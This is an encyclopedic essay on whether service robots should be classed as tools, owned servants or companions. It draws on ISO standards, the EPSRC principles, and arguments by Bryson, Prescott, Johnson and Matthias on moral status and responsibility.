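# Robots as tools, slaves or companions, and how context bears on the choice

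## What is being classified, and what the classes mean

Service robots do useful tasks for people at home or at work, outside industrial manufacturing. They vacuum floors, carry meals along hospital corridors, patrol buildings, teach children and keep older people company. Philosophers, engineers and designers disagree about how to classify them. Some hold that such a robot is a tool, like a dishwasher. Others call it a servant that somebody owns, and a few deliberately use the word "slave". A third camp thinks that at least some robots can be companions. The underlying disagreement is about whether to classify a robot by its own properties, by its relationships with the people around it, or by the setting in which they use it.

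### Service robots in the standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, provides the official definition of a service robot. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary on which its other robot standards draw, defines a service robot as any robot, in personal or professional use, that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment". It defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with motors and some autonomy that travels, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy here means that the machine can do its intended tasks from what it senses, without anyone intervening, so even a robot vacuum cleaner has it. ISO's examples of personal tasks include serving things, cooking, grooming, cleaning, physical support and giving information, but not keeping someone company. Medical robots form a separate category.

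Earlier editions of the vocabulary excluded industrial automation from the definition of a service robot. *World Robotics* (2025), the annual market report of the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), points out that ISO dropped that clause in 2021, so a service robot may now work in a factory. IFR also objects that ISO never defines "personal" and "professional", and that its lists of examples for the two overlap heavily, with cleaning and food handling on both. For its own statistics, IFR therefore classifies robots by who can run them. A consumer robot is one that a layperson can set up and operate safely, and a professional robot is one that needs a trained operator. The consumer robots include a class called "social interaction, companions", for machines whose main purpose is to interact with users at home and entertain them. "Companion" is therefore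 already an official category of robot, though only in market statistics.

ISO's 2014 safety standard for personal care robots, *Robots and robotic devices*, used a more loaded word, "servant", for one of its three main types. The standard covers service robots that directly improve people's quality of life, excluding medical uses. Physical assistant robots support or strengthen the user's body, as a powered suit does, and person carrier robots transport people. The third type, the "mobile servant robot", can move around and serves the people it deals with, for example by bringing them things or giving them information. "Servant" describes a function here. The definition doesn't mention owners or what anyone owes the machine, and BSI, the British standards body, tells consumers in a brochure that the standard does not cover ethical issues.

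ISO may also be dropping the word "servant". For the second edition, it changed the standard's subject from "personal care robots" to "service robots". The 2014 text's example of a robot in autonomous mode is a mobile servant robot waiting for a command. The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), changes this to a service robot and now defines "mobile service robot". In June 2026 the final draft, ISO's *Robotics*, was awaiting approval, and ISO still listed the 2014 edition as current. The standard therefore doesn't prove that engineers regard these robots as servants in any moral sense.

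### Why the definitions vary

In *Classifying Service Robots for Policy*, the philosopher van Wynsberghe (2009) doubted that "service robot" marks out a class. She argued that every robot is a machine for doing people's work, so the word "service" adds nothing. She then considered features that might separate service robots from industrial ones. Interaction with people does not separate them, because factories were already getting robots that work alongside staff, while a pharmacy robot that sorts medicines outside any factory need not interact with anyone. Autonomy does not separate them either, because industrial robots can have it and people steer many robots outside industry by hand. The only remaining difference is where people use the machine. This was roughly the idea of Joseph Engelberger, the roboticist who introduced the category in 1989 to promote robots outside the factory.

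Her own scheme sorts robots by whatever shapes their construction. It has six classes, and a robot can belong to several of them:

- human-friendly robots, which are safe to have around people
- social robots, which communicate in a human-like way to meet social or emotional needs
- humanoid robots, a class of appearance only, in which she also discusses androids and animal-like machines
- human-operated robots
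- autonomous robots
- mobile robots

She treats the field of application (healthcare, the home, education and so on) as a separate matter, because a rule for "healthcare robots" would have to cover both the da Vinci system, a stationary surgical machine that a surgeon controls, and i-Merc, which travels through a hospital delivering meals by itself. Their safety problems have little in common.

By contrast, a new note in the December 2025 draft of ISO's vocabulary, *Robotics* (2025), classifies robots as industrial, service or medical by their intended use. That choice is defensible, but in making it ISO concedes van Wynsberghe's main point. The term "service robot" describes what people want from a machine, but not what the machine looks like, what it can do beyond the task or whether it matters for its own sake.

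### One robot in three places

In an imaginary case, a daughter buys a mobile robot for her mother, a widow of 82. The robot fetches things, reminds her of her tablets and appointments, and talks with her. A company, the provider, runs the robot's software and can change it after the sale. Later the daughter lends the robot to a hospital ward, where it does the same jobs for patients and nurses. When the loan ends, she wipes its memory and sells it to a stranger. Its motors, sensors and casing stay the same throughout.

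Even the official schemes classify this robot differently. *Service robots*, a reference page by the engineers' association IEEE, classes a robot that delivers medication in a hospital as a professional service robot, and the same platform set up for help at home as a personal one. By that scheme, the loan changes the robot's class. IFR's test suggests that it doesn't, because a care robot remains a consumer robot in a professional care centre as long as laypersons can use it, and IFR counts caregivers without special robot training as laypersons. ISO's safety standard complicates the question of whom the robot serves, because it uses "user" for both the person who operates a robot and the person who benefits from it. The widow is probably both, but on the ward a nurse might give the instructions while a patient gets the glass of water.

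### What it is, how people see it, how they should treat it

None of these schemes touches the philosophical dispute, in which "tool", "slave" and "companion" each answer several questions at once.

What a robot is, how people see it, and how people should treat it are three separate questions. The first is about the robot's construction and capacities, including its sensors, its software, and whether it can feel anything. The second is psychological. People readily anthropomorphize, or attribute human qualities to things that are not human, as a child does when she says her teddy bear is sad. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, 2023) describes social robots as machines designed to draw on this tendency. The third question is moral, and engineering data and survey results cannot answer it without a further premise.

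How people see a robot can differ from what it is, and doesn't settle what they owe it. Pearl, an elderly-care robot that van Wynsberghe discusses, had arms for communicating but could not use them to move objects. A person who saw the arms and expected help with the shopping would have been wrong about what kind of robot it was. Similarly, if a survey found that most owners named their robot vacuum cleaners, we would learn something about the owners, but not whether they owed the vacuum cleaners anything.

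Philosophers call a being a *moral patient* if others can wrong it and so owe it something for its own sake. A *moral agent* is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. A healthy adult is both, a newborn baby is a moral patient but not yet a moral agent, and a toaster is neither. *Moral status* is what others owe a being for its own sake, and how much it counts. It may come in degrees. Many people think a dog has some moral status, though less than a child.

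A robot's *social role*, by contrast, is the place it fills among people, such as appliance, assistant or friend. The role can change while the robot stays the same. Similarly, a horse that moves from a racing stable to a riding school to a child's paddock changes roles, but it keeps the same claim not to be made to suffer because it is just as able to suffer in each place.

One of the main disputes is whether robots resemble the horse in this respect. The *properties approach* bases moral status on what a being is like in itself, such as whether it can suffer. The *relational approach* bases it on how a being appears to others and relates to them. Nyholm finds that people's views on whether a social robot can be a moral patient depend on which approach they start from. The answer to the third question depends mainly on the first question under the properties approach, and on the second under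 the relational approach.

### Where the words come from

The link between tools and slaves is much older than robots. In book 1 of the *Politics*, Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones, and he counts slaves among the living. He remarks that if a shuttle could weave and a plectrum could play the lyre without a hand to guide them, master craftsmen would need no assistants and masters would need no slaves. People often read this as a forecast of automation, but the direction of the comparison is at least as interesting. Aristotle classifies a human being as a tool, whereas the modern dispute is about whether a tool belongs in some other class.

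The Czech playwright Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot" in his play *R.U.R.: Rossum's Universal Robots*, which he wrote in 1920 and which premiered in January 1921. The word comes from *robota*, which, as Nyholm notes, roughly means forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial humans who work in a factory, and towards the end of the play they want their freedom. The story gave later writers a picture of the robot as a slave with grievances, which still influences the argument, although the unhappiness of fictional robots is not evidence about real ones such as robot vacuum cleaners.

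Engineers long used the term "master-slave" control for systems in which a person's movements steer a machine, with the operator as master and the robot as slave. In this technical sense, a slave copies the operator's movements and has little or no independence. ISO's 2025 draft uses the term "leader-follower control".

### Tool, slave and companion

A **tool** is only an instrument, so all duties and responsibility connected with it lie with people. Ownership raises no difficulty, and the owner may lend, alter or scrap it. People can still have duties about a tool, but these are *indirect duties*, owed to the owner, bystanders or themselves, for example, rather than to the tool. If a porter on the ward kicks the widow's robot down the stairs, he wrongs the daughter, who owns it. If the robot knocks a patient over, the people to question are those who built it, run it or put it there.

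A **slave**, as the computer scientist Joanna Bryson used the word for robots, is a servant that is property and not a person. "Owned servant" is a clearer name. An owned servant hardly differs from a tool in ownership and responsibility, and people owe it nothing for its own sake. The label adds the role of a servant, which takes instructions, works out some of the details alone, and has a place in a household with someone above it.

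In ordinary use, "slave" implies a person who is wronged by being treated as property, as historical slaves were. Bryson's definition leaves this out. Two people can therefore agree that a robot is a slave when one means that nobody owes it anything and the other means that somebody owes it freedom.

A **companion** is a partner in a lasting relationship that involves an emotional bond and, on stricter definitions, reciprocity, which means roughly that each side does things for the other in return for what it has received. Ownership fits this label less well because nobody owns a friend, although people do own pets they call companions, and the "companion" in IFR's statistics is a product with a price. Partners in a relationship normally owe each other something. If the widow's robot is a companion in the full sense, then she has duties to it and it has duties to her, which would make it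 both a moral patient and a moral agent. Someone who calls the robot a companion may mean much less, perhaps only that she is fond of it and would miss it.

The label causes practical trouble over responsibility. Nyholm adapts a case from the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, in which a care robot advises an elderly woman on what to wear for the weather. One day the advice is wrong and she falls ill. When someone complains, the company points to the small print, where it denies all blame and tells customers to use the robot at their own risk. A human companion who gave such advice could answer for it, and the woman could resent or forgive them. The robot fills the companion's role but cannot answer for its advice, and the company declines to. Nyholm thinks we could either rethink moral responsibility so that it can include artificial agents or limit how far robots may take on such roles.

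## Robots as tools, and the limits of that view

On the tool view, only the people who designed, sold or relied on the care robot can be responsible when it misjudges the weather. The robot is no more responsible than a faulty barometer, and nobody owes it anything. Most people already think about machines this way, but the usual arguments for the view establish less than its defenders want.

### The instrumental theory of technology

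In *The Rights of Machines*, an essay on healthcare robots, the philosopher David Gunkel takes the standard statement of the view of technology as a tool from Martin Heidegger. Heidegger observed that everyone knows two answers to what technology is, that it is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. The two belong together because people set ends and find the means to reach them. Heidegger called this "the instrumental and anthropological definition", and the position that rests on it is the *instrumental theory of technology*.

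On this theory, a machine remains a means to people's ends no matter how sophisticated it becomes. Gunkel points out that this implies machines are neither moral agents nor moral patients.

In support, Gunkel quotes the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argued in *Computer systems* (2006) that future computers, however independently they behave, will still be products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions. Her position is subtler than Gunkel's use of it suggests.

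Johnson starts from five conditions that philosophers of action commonly place on anything that counts as an action, and so as something to praise or blame:

1. An agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour.
4. The behaviour has an effect in the world.
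5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Computers meet all of these except the one about mental states. For example, a computer's internal states can cause it to send a signal that switches off a life-support machine, killing the patient. But Johnson denies that computers have mental states, and above all that they form intentions. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Only John shoots her, because only he formed the intention to do so, and Johnson traces that intention to his freedom.

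Some researchers reply that learning programs are not fully determined either. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether their unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally. This answer is weaker than her conclusion that computers "can never be" independent moral agents, because not knowing whether the resemblance exists doesn't rule it out. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, set a different standard, under which a robot can be a moral agent without being a person. He required, among other things, that the robot be significantly independent of its programmers and operators, and that we can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm.

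Johnson calls computers "moral entities" rather than morally neutral ones, because they belong to the moral world through the people who make and use them. Designers build a machine to respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and users set it to work, so its behaviour reflects their purposes. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She wants moral scrutiny to cover the machine's design as well as its user's conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the milder example of search engines, which influence what people see by putting information in a particular order. A care robot that chooses which reminder to give first would do something similar.

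Johnson's argument is about agency. Even if it succeeds, it leaves open whether anyone could wrong a machine, because something can be a moral patient without being a moral agent.

### The argument in premises

Someone who wants both halves of the tool view, that nobody can wrong a robot and that nobody can rightly blame one, could argue as follows:

1. People make robots to serve human ends.
2. Whatever people make to serve human ends has no ends of its own.
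3. Nobody can wrong a thing that has no ends of its own, or rightly blame it.
4. Therefore nobody can wrong a robot or rightly blame it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the question is whether they are true.

**People make robots to serve human ends.** This is close to true by definition, since ISO defines service robots by the useful tasks they perform. But different people can have different ends for the same robot, and these can conflict. The daughter bought the robot to keep her mother safe, the widow may mainly want someone to talk to, and the provider wants to make money. Knowing that a robot serves human ends also doesn't fully tell us what it is. Johnson points out that a hunter who throws a stick as a spear has turned a natural object into a tool. If use alone can make something a tool, then calling it a tool describes what people do with it, and it may be other things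 as well.

Something people make to serve human ends can also have ends of its own. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd sheep, but a sheepdog also wants to eat and to avoid being kicked. Some parents have had children partly to get help on the farm, and those children have their own ends too. Someone could still argue that things assembled from lifeless parts have no ends of their own, a narrower claim that excludes dogs and children. But they would need a reason to think that assembly can never produce a being with ends, and the fact that someone assembled it for a purpose doesn't give them that reason.

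The idea that robots are tools because people make them for a purpose is appealing mainly because of the robots we know. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger has a goal in the engineer's sense, but we have no good reason to think that reaching the charger matters to it. That is a good reason to call it a tool, but the reason concerns what the machine lacks, not why somebody made it. Rejecting the idea therefore changes little about how we should treat present robots, though it keeps the tool view from covering every possible robot.

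The premise that nobody can wrong a thing that has no ends of its own, or rightly blame it, combines two claims that need separate support. The claim about wronging is plausible if "ends" includes avoiding pain, which is roughly the standard that many defenders of animals use. They follow the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who asked whether animals can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. They usually exclude machines because, they argue, nothing we do to a machine affects its welfare.

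Gunkel thinks this exclusion fails. He mentions Simroid, a robot for training dentists that cries out when a student "hurts" it. The example is weak, because the purpose of the training explains the cry, whether or not the robot feels pain. His stronger points are that nobody can directly observe another being's pain, and that, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued, we can't build a computer that feels pain because we haven't settled what pain is. These points should make us less certain about sophisticated future machines, but they aren't evidence that a robot vacuum cleaner suffers. Defenders of the relational approach reject the claim about wronging, because they don't think moral status depends on a being's inner life.

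Companies pose a different problem for the claim about blame. People create them to serve human ends, yet, as Gunkel notes, the law treats them as persons with rights and responsibilities. A defender of the tool view can answer that a company acts through people who have ends, and that people ultimately pay its fines. A robot has no staff, and no money unless someone gives it some. So the example shows that lawmakers can make an artificial thing legally responsible when they find that useful, but not that the thing deserves blame.

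### The EPSRC principles

In September 2010 two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a meeting on robots in the real world. The participants came from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. They drafted five principles, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017). The group offered the principles as a basis for discussion, not as laws, though the British Standards Institution (BSI) incorporated them into its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots.

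The group first set aside the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require robots to avoid harming people, obey them and protect themselves. Asimov's laws address robots as if they were people. The group wanted rules for the humans who design, sell and use them:

- **Principle 1** calls robots "multi-use tools". Designers should not make them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
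- **Principle 2** makes humans, not robots, the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law. In its commentary the group adds that robots are "just tools".
- **Principle 3** calls robots "products", which designers should make safe and secure. According to the commentary, robots are "simply not people".
- **Principle 4** calls robots "manufactured artefacts". Designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and their machine nature should be transparent.
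- **Principle 5** requires that some person have legal responsibility for each robot, and that others be able to find out who it is.

Principle 4 allows some pretence. Boden and colleagues accept that robot toys may give pleasure, comfort and "even a form of companionship" to people who cannot keep pets, and that a robot may sometimes give an impression of real intelligence. They worry that once an owner has become attached, a manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs or desires and charge the owner or the family for meeting them. Their remedy is to let anyone who owns or deals with a robot "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is and perhaps what its makers built it to do. The group considered visible bar codes and a public register of each robot's functions. They reported that Principle 4 was the hardest rule to express clearly.

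The reasons for such firm language were partly political. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalled striking agreement among the academics at the meeting that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots, together with people's eagerness to invest their own identity in them. Companies and governments could exploit the resulting confusion by setting up a robot as the responsible party. In a journal article with the same title, Bryson (2017) defends the principle that commercially manufactured robots *should* not be responsible parties under the law. A person can accept that as good policy and still think some future robot might be more than a tool. Her further case for keeping robots as property doesn't depend on the wording of the principles.

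### Prescott's reply

However, the group wrote that robots *are* tools, and Prescott (2017) took the statement literally in *Robots are not just tools*. Tony Prescott, a psychologist and robotics researcher at the University of Sheffield, disclosed that he is also a director of Consequential Robotics, which develops companion and assistive robots. He therefore stands to gain if people take robot companions seriously, but readers can check most of his arguments without trusting him.

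Prescott finds it easy to accept principle 1's description of robots as tools, but he notes that the commentary on principle 2 calls them "just tools" and the introduction calls them "simply tools". The added words deny that a robot can also be something else. Prescott thinks the group moved, without argument, from what most current robots are to what robots must be.

He gives "companion" as an example of what the word "just" rules out. He describes tools as physical or mechanical objects that serve a function, and uses "companion" in the stricter sense that includes reciprocity. By these descriptions, one thing could be both. A guide dog comes close, since it does a job and its owner usually loves it. The argument shows that a robot can be a tool without being just a tool, but it doesn't establish that any robot on sale is a companion in this sense, because an owner's affection doesn't make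 the relationship reciprocal.

Prescott also doubts that people will see a robot as a tool once it is clear to them that it is a machine. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of simple, undisguised geometric shapes moving around, and most viewers interpreted the shapes as living beings, chiefly persons. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet crudely animated on a small screen, similarly gave its owners a strong urge to care for it.

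Such reactions need not involve a false belief. People can follow the shapes as a story while knowing they are shapes, just as they can follow a play while knowing its characters are not real. If Prescott is right, attachment is less of a mistake than the group feared, and transparency will not prevent it as well as they hoped.

He then crosses what robots are with how people see them, following an earlier analysis by the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues. This gives four cases, each with its own ethical problems:

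| | People see robots as just tools | People see robots as having psychological capacities |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots are just tools** | Makers and users are responsible for robots. Deceptive design may mislead people about what a robot is. | People may value their relationships with robots, or think that robots suffer when they don't, however transparent the design. |
| **Robots have some significant psychological capacities** | People may treat beings that can suffer as tools, and may create a new class of such beings without realising it. | People will have to live alongside a new kind of being with a psychology of its own. |

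According to Prescott, the principles address only the case in which robots are tools and people see them as tools unless a deceptive design misleads them. This is slightly unfair, because the commentary on principle 4 discusses users who have grown attached to a robot toy, and Bryson's recollections suggest that such attachment was the group's main worry. But the proposed remedy is to give users information, which helps most when the trouble comes from ignorance. Someone who knows exactly what her robot is and loves it anyway would learn nothing new.

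Some robots that are tools already seem like more than that to their owners. Prescott mentions Japanese owners who mourned their Aibo robot dogs, and a proposal in South Korea's Robot Ethics Charter to make it unlawful to damage robots wilfully. Neither seems strange to him, given how people see the robots. He expects some bonds with robots to resemble our attachment to a car or phone, and others our attachment to a pet. A companion robot that could remember shared experiences and talk about them might inspire something closer to a human friendship. Loh and Loh (2023), in *Social Robotics and the Good Life*, add that even robots designed mainly to help with daily tasks often work physically and emotionally close to people.

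All this is compatible with the tool view as a claim about moral status. A hospital that scraps a robot its patients love may breach an indirect duty, one that concerns the robot but is owed to the patients. The difficulty for present robots is therefore practical. A nurse who knows only that the robot is a tool doesn't yet know how to treat it around a patient who is fond of it.

The two cases in which robots have significant psychological capacities describe possible machines. Prescott doesn't claim that such machines exist yet, but he argues that we can't rule them out in advance. Scientists still dispute what emotion and intelligence are in humans, so we have no prior reason to reserve them for living things. One leading theory bases consciousness on the integration of information, which may not need a biological body. Prescott also cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that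 we could unknowingly build robots that suffer. These are reasons to ask how we could tell whether a robot has such capacities, which people who are certain that robots are just tools are unlikely to do.

### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Another challenge to the tool view does not depend on robots having minds. If robots are tools, some person should be answerable when they do harm. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that for machines that learn, there may be no such person.

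He starts from the premise that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary devices, control passes from the manufacturer to the user through the operating manual or common knowledge. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

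Matthias then describes how programmers lose control as their techniques change. A programmer who writes a program line by line can inspect and correct every line. A neural network stores what it has learned as the strengths of many connections, which the person training it can't read directly and can only test. With reinforcement learning, a machine improves by trial and error and may go on learning while it works. Its mistakes are then part of how it learns, and earlier tests don't guarantee what it will do next because its behaviour keeps changing.

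In his household example, Matthias imagines an advanced version of Sony's robot dog that can alter its walk to improve its performance and learns that galloping saves battery power. While galloping round the apartment, it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop and the parents didn't ask for it. Matthias concludes that in cases like this nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible, which he calls the *responsibility gap*. He thinks we must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

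The robot dog was a thought experiment, and he acknowledged that the modified version it required was not on the market. Some learning machines were in regular use by then, including lifts that adapted to the traffic in a building. The gap may therefore be a problem for present robots, but only for those that keep learning after they leave the factory or behave in ways their makers can't predict.

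Johnson has a reply, though she was not writing about robot dogs. She considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may eventually not know how it works. She thinks this makes no difference, because the program learns as someone programmed it to learn, and people who release a machine they can't predict are knowingly taking a risk. The robot dog's manufacturer could not foresee the gallop, but it could foresee that a robot free to change its gait might run into a child, and it could have limited the robot's speed.

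This reply moves responsibility from the accident to the earlier decision to build, sell or use the machine. It works well when the risk was foreseeable and someone could have reduced it. Matthias allows that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, although he regards that as a separate question. If everyone took reasonable precautions, there may still be nobody to blame. But ordinary machines also cause blameless accidents. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a long signal delay, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty in this way, with "fatalists", who think nothing can close the gap.

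The law already assigns the cost of many such accidents. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), AI systems remain objects in the law of civil wrongs, much like dogs, so only persons, such as their owners, manufacturers or users, can be liable. The European Union's new product liability directive extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's summary. Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024) notes that manufacturers may be liable if a product that keeps learning develops unexpectedly harmful behaviour. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). It will make it harder for manufacturers of learning robots to escape liability by arguing that they could not have predicted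 the robots' behaviour.

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but liability rules can settle who pays compensation without settling who deserves blame. The child's parents, for example, might receive money from a manufacturer that did nothing wrong.

The tool view is harder to apply to a machine when no responsible person can be identified. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the examples of an autonomous AI agent that keeps operating after its owner dies and one whose controllers hide behind anonymous shell companies. Principle 5 addresses part of this problem. Boden and colleagues compare the British register of car keepers with the absence of any register for dogs and cats, and prefer the car model for robots so that an injured person can begin to trace who is responsible.

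Too many people share control of the widow's robot on the hospital ward. The daughter owns it, a nurse instructs it, and the provider can change its software overnight. In *ESPCR Principles of Robotics*, Boddington (2016) warns that a robot's exact task in such a complex system may be hard to identify, which makes responsibility hard to divide. But the provider has kept much of the control that Matthias's manufacturer gave up. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. His view fits the company behind the weather-advising robot, which refused all blame.

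## Robots as servants that are owned

Joanna Bryson accepts nearly all of the tool view. She thinks that nobody owes a robot anything for its own sake, and that people are responsible for whatever it does. But in 2010 she argued that robots should be "slaves", a much harsher word than "tools", and many readers remember that word better than her argument.

### Bryson's four claims

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) argued that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as slaves. She wrote it for a book on artificial companions, edited by Yorick Wilks, in which other contributors wanted such machines to take on roles more like a friend's. She defined a robot as any artificial thing that turns perception into action in the real world, which includes a talking digital assistant without wheels or arms.

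She knew what the word would suggest. Slaves are normally people whom someone owns, she wrote, and the African slave trade had tied slavery to racism and cruelty. She then set that meaning aside and explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own". Her argument has four main claims:

1. It is good and useful to have servants, so long as this dehumanises nobody.
2. Something can be a servant without being a person, and a robot can be such a servant.
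3. People may rightly and naturally own robots.
4. Letting people believe that their robots are persons would be wrong.

She adds that it would also be wrong to build robots that we would have to treat as persons.

Bryson's case for servants is partly historical. In a set of British villages surveyed between 1574 and 1821, about 30% of households had servants. Cooking and cleaning for even a moderately sized family could take two people twelve hours a day. But human servants have their own goals, which they deserve to pursue, and people who live and work together as unequals are prone to frustration and exploitation. A robot could provide the help without anyone having to spend their life on it. Bryson expected the first household robots to do care work rather than dust the china. They would support infirm people physically, mind and tutor children, and assist people with poor memories, which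 is roughly the job of the widow's robot.

Her case for owning robots is that people design, make and operate them, and set their goals either directly or by deciding how the robots learn. This doesn't show that ownership is right. The sheepdog in the earlier example has ends of its own even though people bred it for a purpose, and the law once allowed people to own people. Owning a robot is acceptable because the robot is not a person, so the third claim depends on the second. We can safely assume that a robot vacuum cleaner is not a person.

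### The costs of treating robots as persons

The fourth claim is more controversial, because there is an obvious case for treating machines generously. Bryson attributes to Daniel Dennett the view that we should grant agency to anything we can best understand as acting on intentions, since trivialising a sentient being would be worse than indulging a machine. She replies that indulging machines also has drawbacks.

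Some of these losses fall on individuals. People have limited time and attention for relationships, and what they give a robot they can't give to anyone else. Bryson would ask how much time and money a person spends on the robot, what they give up for it, and whether the benefits outweigh the losses, including those to anyone they neglect. She thinks robots are tempting because they are less risky than people. An owner who feels embarrassed can wipe the incident from the robot's memory, and one who is tired can switch it off without consulting it.

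She suspected that radio, television and computer games had already absorbed some of people's drive to socialise, and that this explained the decline in community life that the political scientist Robert Putnam had documented in the United States. She didn't test this conjecture. She also allowed that a robot companion could do more good than harm, since isolated old people are healthier with a companion animal, particularly a dog. If the widow would otherwise talk to nobody, her conversations with the robot don't replace any human contact. If her daughter visits less often because the robot is there, the widow loses some of her daughter's company, even if both of them regard the robot as an appliance.

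Institutions can misuse the idea of robot persons to avoid responsibility. Some researchers suggested that battlefield robots might make more ethical decisions than soldiers, and Bryson worried that an army could then blame the robot. She compared this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees, while ignoring the chain of command that had created their working environment. If armies could blame robots, she expected police forces and post offices to do the same.

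Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. When a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. The example supports a slightly different conclusion from hers, because no passenger thinks the ticket machine is a person. The railway reduced its responsibility by removing the staff, just as the company behind the weather-advising robot did with small print. Persuading the public that robots are machines would therefore remove only one way for companies to avoid blame.

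Bryson's remedy is to inform the public. Some people talk to their plants and some to their doorknobs, she notes, but their neighbours and relatives know that doorknobs don't understand. She doesn't mind if people name or pet their robots, but she wants most people to know that robots are machines, and to spend time and money on them roughly in proportion to their usefulness.

Bryson offers another metaphor, the *extended mind*, for people who object to having any kind of servant or slave at home. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can include things outside the head, such as a notebook that someone with a failing memory relies on. Bryson suggests that a robot with no goals except those it takes from its user could similarly be an extension of that user. The robot that reminds the widow to take her tablets would then be part of how she remembers.

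This metaphor is more attractive than the servant because it involves no master. But it requires the robot's goals to come from the user, and the widow's daughter and the provider also gave her robot goals. If the provider changes the software so that the robot recommends the provider's paid services, the robot no longer simply extends her mind. In an interview for the Philosophy Talk radio programme *Could Robots Be Persons?* (2022), Bryson herself worried that artificial friends might really be "corporate extensions" inserted into people's households.

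### What builders owe

Bryson thinks that owners should have no obligations to their robots beyond the ordinary decency that applies to any artefact, such as not smashing a rare car with a sledgehammer. But she doesn't think this comes about by itself. She makes it the duty of the people who build robots:

- They should back up the robot's memory continuously, by wireless, somewhere outside the home.
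- They should mass-produce its body and make the parts easy to exchange.
- They should not make it suffer, and should make sure that owners know it doesn't.
- They should avoid a human-like form if they can.
- They should give owners access to the program as well as to the friendly interface, so that owners can form a more accurate idea of the machine.

The aim is for nobody to hesitate between saving a human and saving a robot from a burning building. If the widow's flat burned down, the daughter could buy a new robot body, load the stored memory and have the same assistant back, though it might need some retraining in the new flat.

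The backup means that the owner loses little in the fire, but it doesn't show that the fire would do the robot no harm. Burning would hurt a person just as much if a perfect copy of her memories were stored elsewhere. Only the absence of suffering shows that the robot wouldn't be harmed. Bryson thought it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer, and saw no reason to try. Engineers could program a robot to report ill-treatment, or to avoid anyone damaging it until its owner has been told, without making it feel anything. A robot would find failing to reach its goals distressing only if someone had programmed it to.

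Her rules also depend on the provider more than she acknowledged. The backup is probably stored on the provider's computers, so the robot is replaceable only while the provider stays in business and keeps supporting it. Continuous backup also sends a constant record of the widow's daily life outside her home. And an owner may not want a replacement. If the widow is attached to this particular robot, an identical new one might not comfort her much.

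### Moral status as a design choice

In her later work Bryson relied less on what robots are and more on what we should make. "Patiency" is the condition of being a moral patient, and Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, concedes at the start that a society can treat artefacts as moral patients if it wants to. Societies already do this with particular books and flags. She asks whether experts should recommend it for intelligent machines, and who would benefit. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

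1. People design both their moral rules and their robots. With robots, we therefore have to decide what status to grant them and also what sort of thing to build.
2. Moral rules should be coherent and should disrupt existing norms as little as possible.
3. Making robots moral agents or patients would benefit people little, and would help sellers and operators to escape responsibility.
4. Robots would lose nothing if we never made them moral patients.
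5. Therefore we should not build AI to which we would have obligations.

Bryson thinks the main benefit to people of making objects to which we owe moral status would be to feed our egos. She allows that, in the long run, it might be a simpler way to control very complex intelligence, and that this could conceivably outweigh the drawbacks. The third premise therefore depends on how the benefits and drawbacks are weighed, and someone who expected greater benefits from such machines could reject it.

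In her fourth premise, Bryson answers critics who accused her of ignoring the machines' own welfare. She says she protects robots by recommending that nobody build one that fears injury, longs for higher status or has to compete with us for resources. Robots would lose something by this only if things nobody has built have rights. Bryson says this lets her stay agnostic about whether machines have experiences, since builders can leave out any motivation that involves suffering. But in the same passage she states that none of today's AI systems suffer, which is not an agnostic claim. If we can't tell whether a machine has experiences, we can't be certain which motivations to leave out.

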